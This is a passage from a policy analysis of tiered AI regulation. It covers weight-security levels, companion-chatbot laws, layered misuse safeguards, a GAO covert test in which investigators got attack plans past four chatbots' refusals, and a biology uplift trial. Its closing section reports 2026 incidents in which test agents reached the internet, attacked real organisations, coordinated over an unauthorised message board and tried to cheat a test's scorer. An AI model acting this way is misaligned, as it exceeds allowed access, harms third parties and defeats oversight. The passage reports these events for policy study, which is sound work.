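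This freedom meant that officials had to judge every plan separately, which was slow. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that the department would need another seven to nine years to review about 3,120 waiting plans. In 2014 Congress added a faster route for tiers 3 and 4, which let a plant adopt a set list of measures. GAO reported in 2017 that only 2 of 2,496 eligible plants had used it. Many companies had already written a plan by the time the faster route opened, so the low uptake isn't a fair test of whether they prefer flexible rules.

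The programme's authority, which Congress had never made permanent, expired on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul objected to a quick vote in the Senate. Since then CISA has been unable to inspect plants, enforce their security plans or require them to report their chemicals. It also can't check plant workers against the federal terrorist watchlist. CISA still offers voluntary advice through a programme called ChemLock, and separate federal rules on chemical accidents still apply.

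Two years after the lapse, Congress had still not restored the authority. The decline in security is hard to measure because the reports and inspections that would have shown it ended too. The information CISA had already collected is also a risk. In January 2024 hackers broke into the online system that held plants' chemical reports and security plans. CISA found no evidence of data theft but warned the plants that it was possible. A regulator that collected the security plans of every frontier AI developer would be an even more attractive target.

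### Prescribed measures and required outcomes

A prescriptive standard specifies what a company must do. The Category I rules, for instance, require at least 0.2 footcandles of light at ground level, and members of an armed response team generally have to run a mile in 8 minutes and 30 seconds. The definitions of physical barriers include the thickness of fence wire and the angle of the barbed wire on top. An inspector can check such rules with a light meter or a stopwatch, and a company knows when it has complied.

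A performance standard sets the outcome instead. eCFR's *§ 73.45 Performance capabilities for fixed site physical protection systems* requires a Category I site to prevent unauthorised people from entering material areas, and to detect attempts to enter by stealth or force. This is closer to what the regulator wants, because a site could have perfect lighting and fast guards and still fail to stop the stated attacker. The weakness is that somebody has to judge whether a particular plan would work.

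Category I combines the two. The regulation lists measures, but the NRC can require more of them, or accept different ones if the site's overall protection is just as good.

In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed basing its security rules much more on outcomes. The proposal would keep the design basis threat but remove the minimum of ten armed responders at a power plant, and the owner would work out how many it needs to defeat that threat. It would also drop the fixed lighting level for power plants, since modern sensors can detect intruders without it. Comments closed on 27 July, and the NRC appears not to have issued a final rule by late November.

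The proposal would reward safer design by exempting a reactor from most of the power plant security rule if its owner could show that the stated attacker cannot cause a radiation release above a set dose. The owner could not count guards, alarms or operators when showing this. AI rules could similarly distinguish a model that never learned how to make a pathogen from one that learned but refuses to help, because someone can remove the refusal.

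Other changes are harder to defend as a move toward outcomes. Power plants would hold two tactical drills a year for their guards instead of four. Each guard would take part in a mock attack once every three years instead of every year, although the plant would still hold at least one full exercise a year. If owners get more freedom over how they stop an attacker, regulators need more evidence that the chosen methods work, and these exercises are some of the best evidence available.

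The proposal also shows how a tier can become outdated when nobody is in it. The Category II rules date from 1979. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered fuel facilities in Categories I and III to add security. It never developed equivalent measures for Category II, where the only sites licensed for such amounts were non-power reactors. New types of reactor may now use uranium enriched to just under 20 percent, which can put fuel facilities in Category II. The NRC wants to fill the gap with rules based mostly on outcomes. The highest tier of an AI law could have the same problem, because it might be empty for years and then suddenly apply.

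### The cost objection

Many people think nuclear regulation costs too much for the safety it provides. Licensing can take years, and companies pay for staff and equipment whether or not these reduce the risk. Delay also does harm by keeping coal and gas plants running in place of new reactors. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, chairman Ho Nieh says the security rules reflect "the threats and technologies of the past". FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that supporters of a separate licensing change, including the Heritage Foundation and two reactor companies, called the traditional process slow and expensive.

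Critics reply that an owner that cuts its guard force keeps the savings, while a successful attack could contaminate the land of people who had no say in the decision. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC, makes this kind of argument against the June proposal. It says the rule is meant simply to save owners money and that the rule would leave plants more vulnerable to attacks that could cause meltdowns.

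The savings are also fairly small. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the whole package, including changes to drug testing and fatigue rules, would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, or about $45 million to $52 million a year. Even if all the money went to the roughly 94 operating power reactors in the United States, each would save only around half a million dollars a year, which is very little compared with the cost of running a reactor. This suggests that relaxing the security rules would do little to make nuclear power cheaper. It doesn't settle the argument about licensing or construction, because security is just one part of the cost of regulation.

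The cost objection seems right for requirements that no longer improve protection, such as a lighting level that sensors have made unnecessary. It is much weaker for exercises and inspectors, because the regulator uses them to check whether the protection works. Performance standards also move some of the cost from companies to the government, because officials have to evaluate each plan on its merits. The NRC may struggle to do this because it is losing staff faster than usual, and the White House's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the people who had left were the most senior and experienced, and that interns and fellows would replace them.

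## Security levels for protecting model weights

A thief who runs stolen weights on other machines escapes the developer's monitoring and access controls, and the developer can't recall the copy. The stolen model still tends to refuse dangerous requests, but the thief can train it to stop refusing. Of the five measures against misuse on GovAI's list, only filtering the training data keeps much of its value after a theft, because the thief would have to find the missing knowledge and teach it to the model.

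Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Besides the weights, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights.

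### Five attackers and five levels

The SL1 to SL5 scale comes from the same report, by Sella Nevo and five co-authors. They interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies. They defined five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. Each class can do everything the classes below it can.

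They then listed 38 methods of attack in nine groups. Some are ordinary, such as cracking passwords or exploiting software that nobody has updated. Others are better suited to an intelligence service, such as planting a job candidate, tampering with equipment before delivery or picking up signals that electronics give off. The experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. A defence generally goes into the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1 for the method it counters. Eight methods were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but not for the top two, so a company that prepares only for criminals could overlook them.

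| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Multifactor authentication; access logs; regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers; encryption whenever weights move; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; approval by several people for sensitive access; two independent layers of security |
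| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; chips that keep weights protected while the model runs; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

The measures are RAND's estimate of the minimum needed to stop each attacker. RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company could adopt nearly all of them and still lose its weights through a forgotten, less protected copy.

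The SL4 limit on outgoing data relies on model weights being much larger than the answers a model produces. If the weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 33 minutes over a connection that carries 1 gigabyte a second. At 1 megabyte a second, it would take 23 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice. That connection could still carry more than 100,000 words of answers every second. The experts disagreed strongly about this measure. Some thought it would prevent theft with little effect on legitimate use, while others thought it would be ineffective and very disruptive.

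Experts agreed much more about SL1 and SL2 than about the higher levels. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A claim to have reached SL4 is therefore a less reliable guide to actual protection than a claim to have reached SL2.

### SL5 in 2024 and since

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. A commercial model has to answer customers over the internet, and RAND thought that nobody could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Some necessary equipment didn't exist yet, such as specialised secure hardware that would let a company serve customers without exposing the weights. Companies would probably also need help from national security agencies.

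The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, has since started to turn SL5 into an engineering plan. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a first draft from March 2026, assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It places the weights in "weight enclaves", each within a single building. Only tested and signed code can run there, and a physical limit on the connection should keep the weights in even if the other defences fail. Researchers work on a larger surrounding network that has no connection to the outside world. Large transfers between enclaves travel on encrypted drives.

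The draft leaves several problems open. Current AI chips lack some of the required protections, and their manufacturers don't design them to withstand physical attack. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure a long-distance network link against a state. If no one can secure such links, developers may be unable to spread one training run over several sites, or may have to do it very differently. The draft also has no measures specifically for a model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems, although many of its defences against spies would also help there.

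Money is another obstacle. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that each added layer of protection costs much more than the last, while most of the benefit goes to society rather than the company that pays. It suggests that governments share the cost, guarantee purchases or provide shared infrastructure.

### What developers say about their own security

METR compared twelve company policies in March 2025 and found commitments to secure model weights in all but one, that of the South Korean company Naver. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND study, describes two developers that have since reported acting on such commitments. Anthropic announced stricter protections in May 2025, when it could not rule out that its latest model might help someone develop biological weapons. Google strengthened its security after finding that a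 Gemini model was approaching a threshold for helping with damaging cyberattacks.

These are the companies' own accounts. METR compared written policies and did not test anyone's defences. A RAND follow-up on protecting research ideas says that the measures at the lower levels are close to practices that most frontier developers "might already be implementing", but this is a guess. Developers also follow different security standards, so two companies that claim strong protection may mean different things. No published inspection appears to establish whether any leading developer meets SL3 or SL4.

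The limited outside evidence gives some reason for doubt. Mitch and colleagues note that former employees of frontier developers have described a lax approach to safety and security. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI shows that the company's restrictions on its own systems can fail, though not that an outsider could have taken the weights. It is encouraging that senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but this doesn't mean that either company meets the standard.

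### Has China already taken weights?

After the November 2026 US elections, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it "seems entirely possible" that the Chinese government can steal weights from American companies and is already doing so. He gave no evidence. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, has said he is 90 percent sure that China has spies at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, called that claim irresponsible. Even if Coxon is right, the spies may not have access to the weights.

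The official accusations concern distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Moon (2026), in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, reported that the NSA, CISA and the FBI had accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. The New Indian Express' *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026) names six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, which allegedly used millions of exchanges with the models. Distillation is legal in itself, and in talks in July Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. It can transfer selected skills to a smaller model but can't reproduce everything a leading model can do.

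RAND counts distillation among its 38 attack methods, so the accusation is relevant to the security levels. But protecting the weight files does not stop distillation. The useful defences are limiting how much each account can query the model and monitoring for suspicious query patterns.

The public evidence supports the claim that models are being copied through their answers, but no official source cited here supports the claim that China is taking weights. The lack of an accusation is only weak reassurance. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and a government that discovered such a theft might keep it secret. China could plausibly take weights, because no developer is known to have security that would stop a top-priority state operation.

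### Lessons from eight other security regimes

Defining security levels doesn't make developers meet them. To find out what would, Mitch and colleagues studied US security rules for chemical plants, nuclear reactors, the electric grid, health records, payment cards, government cloud services, classified information and defence contractors' data. They concluded that an effective regime needs four elements: a leading body with enough authority, staff and expertise; clear security requirements; a way to verify compliance; and enforcement.

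Regimes that lack one of these tend to have gaps. The electric grid's industry body had no legal power to make utilities follow its standards, and some ignored them until Congress made enforcement possible in 2005. The office that investigates breaches of health records lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints rose. Defence contractors are probably the most relevant case for AI. They at first certified their own cybersecurity, but auditors who checked a sample in 2019 found that some lacked basics such as multifactor authentication. AI developers' statements about their own security deserve similar caution.

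Mitch and colleagues then describe four models for AI:

| Model | How it would work | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress passes a law, and an institute in the Department of Commerce inspects developers and penalises violations | Covers every high-risk developer; can demand protection against states | Highest cost to industry; officials may lack expertise; companies may just tick boxes |
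| Authorisation for federal use | A developer must pass an independent audit before federal agencies can use its models | Quick to set up under existing purchasing rules; moderate burden | Misses developers that don't sell to the government; strict rules may put sellers off |
| Industry certification | A consortium sets standards, approves auditors and publishes the results | Uses developers' expertise and is more likely to win their support | Weak reasons to join; commercial interests may lower the bar |
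| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own measures, while the government shares intelligence, tests defences and helps vet staff | No burden on developers; can fix particular weaknesses | Uneven security, with no way to compel a careless developer |

The first model is the most detailed. Its example thresholds put AI models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in the top tier, where government teams would try to break in and the developer would face regular audits. Developers would have to report serious security incidents within 72 hours. A critical violation could cost $10 million plus, for instance, $5 million for each further day, up to a cap of perhaps 2 percent of annual revenue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that cap would be $200 million, which the fine would reach after 38 further days. After that, the regulator would have to rely mainly on its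 power to halt training or deployment.

The security levels in these proposals don't quite match the threat. The top tier of the government-enforced model is supposed to stop sophisticated states, but its standards correspond roughly to SL3 and SL4. To be authorised for federal use, models that handle secret data would need the equivalent of SL5, which a developer probably couldn't provide today. A law would need to specify whether a company must withstand a state's routine operations or its most determined ones.

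Mitch and colleagues don't recommend a single model. They say the choice depends on how dangerous policymakers think AI could become, and they had too little public data to tell which existing regimes produce the best security. For models whose theft could lead to mass deaths, government enforcement seems the best choice, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company and a voluntary scheme wouldn't bind the developer most likely to neglect security. The help offered under the fourth model would still be needed, since a company can't run counterintelligence against a foreign state by itself.

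### Security takes longer to build than a model

A capability threshold leaves little time to strengthen security if the developer tests the model only after training. Suppose a developer with SL3 protection finishes training a model in January, and tests in February show that it needs SL5. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which means August at the earliest. That assumes the buildings, chips and vetted staff are already in place. Without them, the switch would take years. Anyone who copies the weights before the switch will still have them after security improves.

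The Task Force therefore started with the measures that take longest. A secure facility has to be designed and built, and chip makers need years to add new security features, so a developer has to approach them while the chip is still being designed. The Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. It is planning mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research, and it notes in its draft that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028. Even if the work stays on schedule, the security measures could be ready only after the models they were meant to protect have been built.

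One option is to tie security requirements to training compute, so that developers know in advance what protections they have to build. A compute threshold will cover some harmless models, but wasting money on protecting them is a smaller mistake than leaving a dangerous model open to theft, which nobody can undo. The timing of release and the choice of misuse safeguards could still depend on capability tests.

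A law could also require developers above the compute threshold to prepare the buildings, hardware and staff for an isolated network by a set date, but to move to that network only when a model's capabilities required it. If a model reached those capabilities before the facility was ready, the developer would have to stop training it and either keep it offline under the best protection available or delete it. This rule would be severe, but without it a late developer would gain an advantage over one that had prepared on time. The EU's Code of Practice and an Illinois law already contain duties to protect weights, but a duty that starts when the weights exist doesn't by itself ensure that a facility is finished in time.

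### Slower research and closed weights

Strict security makes research slower. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than lower levels do. Some of its experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or unworkable. Researchers who have to wait for approval before they run new code will try fewer ideas. Small companies would suffer most, since many start-ups with fewer than 50 employees already find the security rules for defence work a serious barrier. Mitch and colleagues also mention the risk that foreign competitors with looser rules would catch up.

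Most researchers need to use a model but don't need to copy it. A well-designed interface lets them run experiments while the weights stay where they are, which allows wider access at less risk. An isolated network is also less of a burden for a company whose best model mainly does research in-house, because that model doesn't have to serve customers. Slow security procedures might gradually erode a developer's lead over foreign competitors, but theft of its weights can end that lead overnight. These arguments for strict security are strongest for a few very capable models. They don't justify SL4 for an ordinary chatbot, and a small company that trains nothing near the frontier should face little more than basic security requirements.

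When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, so guarding the developer's own copies no longer serves any purpose. A rule that requires SL3 or higher for a class of models therefore also prohibits their open release. That is a real loss, because outside researchers can examine open models closely and companies can adapt them without depending on a large developer. But publication gives every attacker in RAND's five classes what they would otherwise have to steal, and the developer can't reverse it. RAND suggests basing the decision on whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it. By that test, most models could remain open, and the prohibition would apply only to those whose theft would be a serious danger.

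The arrangement works only if every developer of comparable models follows it. If one company publishes a model that can help make a biological weapon, its competitors have much less reason to spend billions guarding models with the same ability. A regulator could then relax the security requirement for that ability, but preventing the first release would be better. A national law can stop companies within its jurisdiction from releasing such a model, but not developers abroad.

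## Everyday harms and misuse: chatbot rules and a government test

Protecting a model's weights doesn't help a teenager who confides in a chatbot and gets dangerous advice, or stop a criminal with a paid account. Safeguards for these two cases need different triggers, because everyday harm depends mostly on how many people use a chatbot and how vulnerable they are, while deliberate misuse depends much more on what the model can do.

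### A modest model with many young users

People often talk to companion chatbots as they would to a friend or a romantic partner, and these chatbots don't need a frontier model. Suppose a companion app running on a modest model has 20 million young users and gives seriously harmful advice to 1 in 100,000 of them each year, or 200 people. A frontier model with 50,000 professional users could be ten times as likely to give each user such advice and would still give it to only 5 people a year.

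Capability has some influence on everyday harm, but more of it could either increase or reduce that harm. A more capable model may detect sooner that a user is in distress, but it may also be better at keeping a lonely user talking. A compute threshold doesn't separate these effects, and it wouldn't cover the companion app at all.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, therefore has no threshold for size or capability. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It exempts customer service bots, most voice assistants on smart speakers, and video game characters that stick to the game. The duties fall on the operator, meaning whoever offers the chatbot to people in California, which may be a different company from the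 one that trained the model. An operator must:

- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service
- tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human
- remind users it knows are minors, by default at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
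- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexually explicit conduct

Most of these duties took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes SB 243 as the first enacted companion chatbot law with protections tailored to minors. New York's earlier law had no such protections. Before SB 243 passed, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned that it could also cover general assistants and study bots if they sustain a relationship with the user. That broader coverage seems reasonable, since a lonely teenager may also confide in a homework helper.

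The protections for minors apply only to users the operator knows are minors, and the law doesn't require an age check. An operator that never asks users their age may therefore have fewer duties than one that does.

Verification is also weak. From July 2027 operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made and which protocols they use, but the law doesn't provide for inspections. The number of referrals is also hard to interpret, because a high figure could mean that the operator is careful or that many users are in distress.

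Enforcement depends on injured users suing. A court can order the operator to comply and award legal fees plus actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The potential penalty therefore grows with the number of people harmed, although the operator's duties don't grow with its user base. If 10,000 users were injured by one violation each, they could claim at least $10 million. But each user has to notice the violation, show an injury and go to court, which is a lot to expect of a child in distress. SB 300, a bill to amend the law's main duties, was still in the State Assembly in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2026).

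China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect in July 2026, also target a type of service. The EU has chosen to ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. Tiers based on model capability or user numbers would make little sense for this kind of harm, because a small image model can already do the full harm, and it is unacceptable however few users there are.

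### Counting users

The EU's Digital Services Act is the best-known example of scaling duties by reach. It places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each year they must assess the risks they pose to society, and they must also reduce those risks and pay for independent audits.

Regulators can count users far more easily than they can measure a model's capability, and a service with 45 million users can usually afford an auditor. But a 45-million-user threshold is probably much too high for companion chatbots, since an app with two million lonely teenagers would fall far below it. The one-million-user threshold for child protection plans in Utah's failed HB 286 fits better because it reflects who the users are as well as how many there are.

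Some duties should apply regardless of how many users a company has. A start-up with 1,000 users can afford a suicide-prevention protocol, and California is right to require one from every operator. User thresholds are better suited to expensive duties, such as outside audits or research into how months of daily use affect children.

### Layers of protection against misuse

One user can be enough to cause serious harm through deliberate misuse. A model that could help make a biological weapon would be dangerous even with only a thousand users, if one of them had the intent and the means.

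Developers use several safeguards together because each one sometimes fails. Anthropic told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that the company assumes any single protection can be defeated, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The table lists the main safeguards, with a rough judgement of when each becomes worth using.

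| Layer | How it works | Main cost | When it is worth it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | The model learns to turn down harmful requests | It also refuses some harmless ones | Any public chatbot |
| Filters | Separate software checks requests and answers, and blocks dangerous ones | Extra computing; blocked research questions | Any public chatbot for the worst content; stricter filters as the model gets better at dangerous subjects |
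| Account monitoring | Software and staff look for suspicious patterns and suspend users | Privacy; staff time; false alarms | Once the model can give useful help with a long, harmful project |
| Identity checks | Users prove who they are | No anonymous use; a store of sensitive data | Abilities that could cause many deaths or very widespread damage |
| Restricted access | Only vetted people or organisations can use certain abilities | Legitimate users wait or miss out | Abilities for which a single misuse could be a disaster |

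If three layers each miss one dangerous request in ten, and they fail independently, only one dangerous request in a thousand gets past all three. Real layers don't fail independently, because a request that seems harmless may get past both the model and the filter. Identity checks are useful partly because they don't depend on judging the request.

Identity checks also take much more of users' time. If 10 million people each spend five minutes proving who they are, the total is about 830,000 hours. That would be absurd for a recipe chatbot, but justified if it kept even one capable terrorist away from a model that could help start an epidemic.

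Developers that monitor their users must also decide what to do about suspicious ones. In June 2025 OpenAI banned an account over activity linked to violence. Eight months later, the 18-year-old connected to the account killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI said it had not told the police because nothing pointed to an imminent attack, AFP (2026) reported, and the family of a badly injured girl is suing the company. But developers can't report every user they flag. With 100 million users, a system that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 would send the police 100,000 false reports. A law could at least specify how serious and specific a threat must be before a developer has to report it, instead of leaving each company to decide.

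*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* turns the last two layers into a scale. Anyone could use the lowest tier, which is for education, anonymously. The middle tier, for research and development, would have registration, identity checks and monitoring that become stricter as capability rises. In the top tier, only vetted organisations could use models at or near the frontier, and the provider would record all use. An independent body would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the area it works in, and its purpose and safety record. The highest of these ratings would decide the tier, so a developer couldn't get a powerful model into the lowest tier by calling it educational.

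The top tier seems too strict to apply to whole models, because it would take today's leading chatbots away from the general public, and most of what people do with them is harmless. Restricting particular abilities would make more sense. The same model could then help anyone with a tax return but answer advanced questions about pathogens only for vetted laboratories. This works only while the developer runs the model. Once the weights are published, other people can cheaply remove even the model's refusals. The MAIAM proposal cites researchers who did this to one of Meta's open models for less than $200 of computing.

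### The GAO test

In spring 2026, GAO investigators posed as ordinary users and tried to get attack plans from the four most-used platforms at the time, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The companies did not know about the test. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), released on 18 November, describes two scenarios: a bombing intended to kill many people, and sabotage of the power grid to damage the economy. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and did not reveal which platform produced which result.

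The safeguards on all four platforms reacted, for example by refusing requests, but the investigators got past them every time and had usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours. After research, site visits and interviews with experts, GAO judged the plans largely viable, although some details were wrong.

The versions tested were Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026). All four companies say their products have improved since. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often and suggested safer alternatives, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). This is limited evidence because OpenAI ran the check itself and replayed old requests, whereas a real attacker would adapt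 to the new model's refusals.

GAO acknowledges several limits to the test. The test involved too few trials to estimate how often the safeguards fail, and it can't be used to rank the companies, because they faced different scenarios. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). They didn't test every step, and whether a real attack succeeded would depend on much more than the information.

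Anthropic's main objection, and a strong one, is that GAO had no comparison group working without AI, so the test doesn't measure uplift, or how much the model adds to what a person could do without it. On its summary page, GAO concedes that the information wasn't new, but says the platforms assembled it within hours rather than weeks or months. GAO also told Anthropic that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of the investigation. The claim about weeks or months is therefore an estimate, however plausible, and not a result of the test.

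The safeguards still failed to withhold this kind of help, even though GAO used only common techniques. Monitoring doesn't appear to have worked much better. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether that was a safety measure or an error. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it moderates accounts differently by type and that paid US accounts like GAO's have a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. But a subscription is a very weak identity check, since a terrorist can buy one too.

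OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and SpaceXAI could all have truthfully told a regulator that they had misuse safeguards, so they would have complied with a law that required only that safeguards exist. A covert test, like the mock attacks at nuclear sites, measures whether the protection works. A regulator could repeat the test every few months, with the same scenarios on every platform and a comparison group that uses only the internet. These changes would answer most of the objections to GAO's version.

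### Novices in a laboratory

A trial in Massachusetts did have such a comparison group. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory work that resembles the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The models ran without their safety classifiers, a type of filter. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

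The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus used as a laboratory tool. In the group with chatbots, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the group without. The difference could easily be due to chance.

The models may still have helped. Of the people with chatbots, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with chatbots also succeeded about six days earlier and got further in 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A pooled analysis, which the researchers added after seeing the results, estimates that a chatbot makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so chatbots could have somewhat reduced the chance of success or more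 than doubled it.

The range is wide because few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without chatbots and 40 percent with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant roughly 12 percent success instead of 6.6. The result makes a huge effect unlikely for these models and users, but it can't exclude a smaller one that would still worry a biosecurity official.

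### Why an answer is not an attack

Models do very well on written biology tests, but one reason they helped so little here is that those tests tend to use questions from experts, who know what to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong, which beginners often can't. In the DNA task, the models frequently suggested incorrect sequences and materials. The people using them requested the right materials sooner than the internet group did, but no more often. Hong and colleagues also found that heavier use of the models did not predict success at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because it's easier to learn a hand movement by watching someone do it.

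The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy materials or avoid attention. But a real attacker might have more training, more than eight weeks and a newer model. Someone with laboratory skills may need only one correct answer that a beginner couldn't use. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

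GAO's scenarios and the trial differ in how much skill a person needs to turn a chatbot's answer into harm. Assembling a plan from public information is mostly reading and writing, which chatbots do well, while growing cells takes practice. GAO's Kevin Walsh pointed out that a chatbot can't go to the store for the user, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. He added that AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions, could take over more of the steps.

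This is already happening in cybersecurity, where an attacker can work entirely on a computer, without a laboratory or manual skill. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to launch a widespread attack on devices with weak passwords. Therefore, if cyber and biological misuse were equally severe, stricter safeguards should start at a lower level of model capability for cyber misuse than for biological misuse. But an epidemic could kill far more people than most cyberattacks, which is a reason to be strict about biology even while the evidence of uplift there is weak.

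The companies' own thresholds for biological and cyber abilities depend on judgements of this kind. Trials with people are the most direct way to inform those judgements, but they are slow. Hong and colleagues published six months after their last session, and a developer that waited that long before every release would fall behind its competitors. Developers will have to use quick tests to set a new model's tier, and occasional trials to check whether those tests overstate or understate what people can do with it. The 2025 result is a poor reason to relax a safeguard until there is a trial with current models.

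## Loss of control: the 2026 agent incidents and the strictest requirements

Filters, identity checks and account monitoring are meant to stop people who want to do harm. They would not have stopped the AI agents that targeted real organisations during cybersecurity tests in 2026, because nobody had asked those agents to attack anyone real. OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute reported such cases that summer, and these cases are the best public evidence so far on loss of control.

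### Three sets of tests

OpenAI was testing its agents internally on a hacking test called ExploitGym. The agents ran with reduced safeguards, but controls should have kept them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that only OpenAI staff could use. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that this model powered roughly 95 percent of the agents and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

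Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI to find out what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Each agent had its own sealed environment, but they communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on the whole test, according to a summary of the same title by one of the investigators (Greenblatt, 2026). They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheat.

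OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and the review found six affected runs, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models should have been attacking fictional targets in an isolated environment, but someone had set up the test wrongly. Paganini's *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (2026) reports that the three models involved, one an internal prototype, behaved differently from one another once there were signs that the targets were real.

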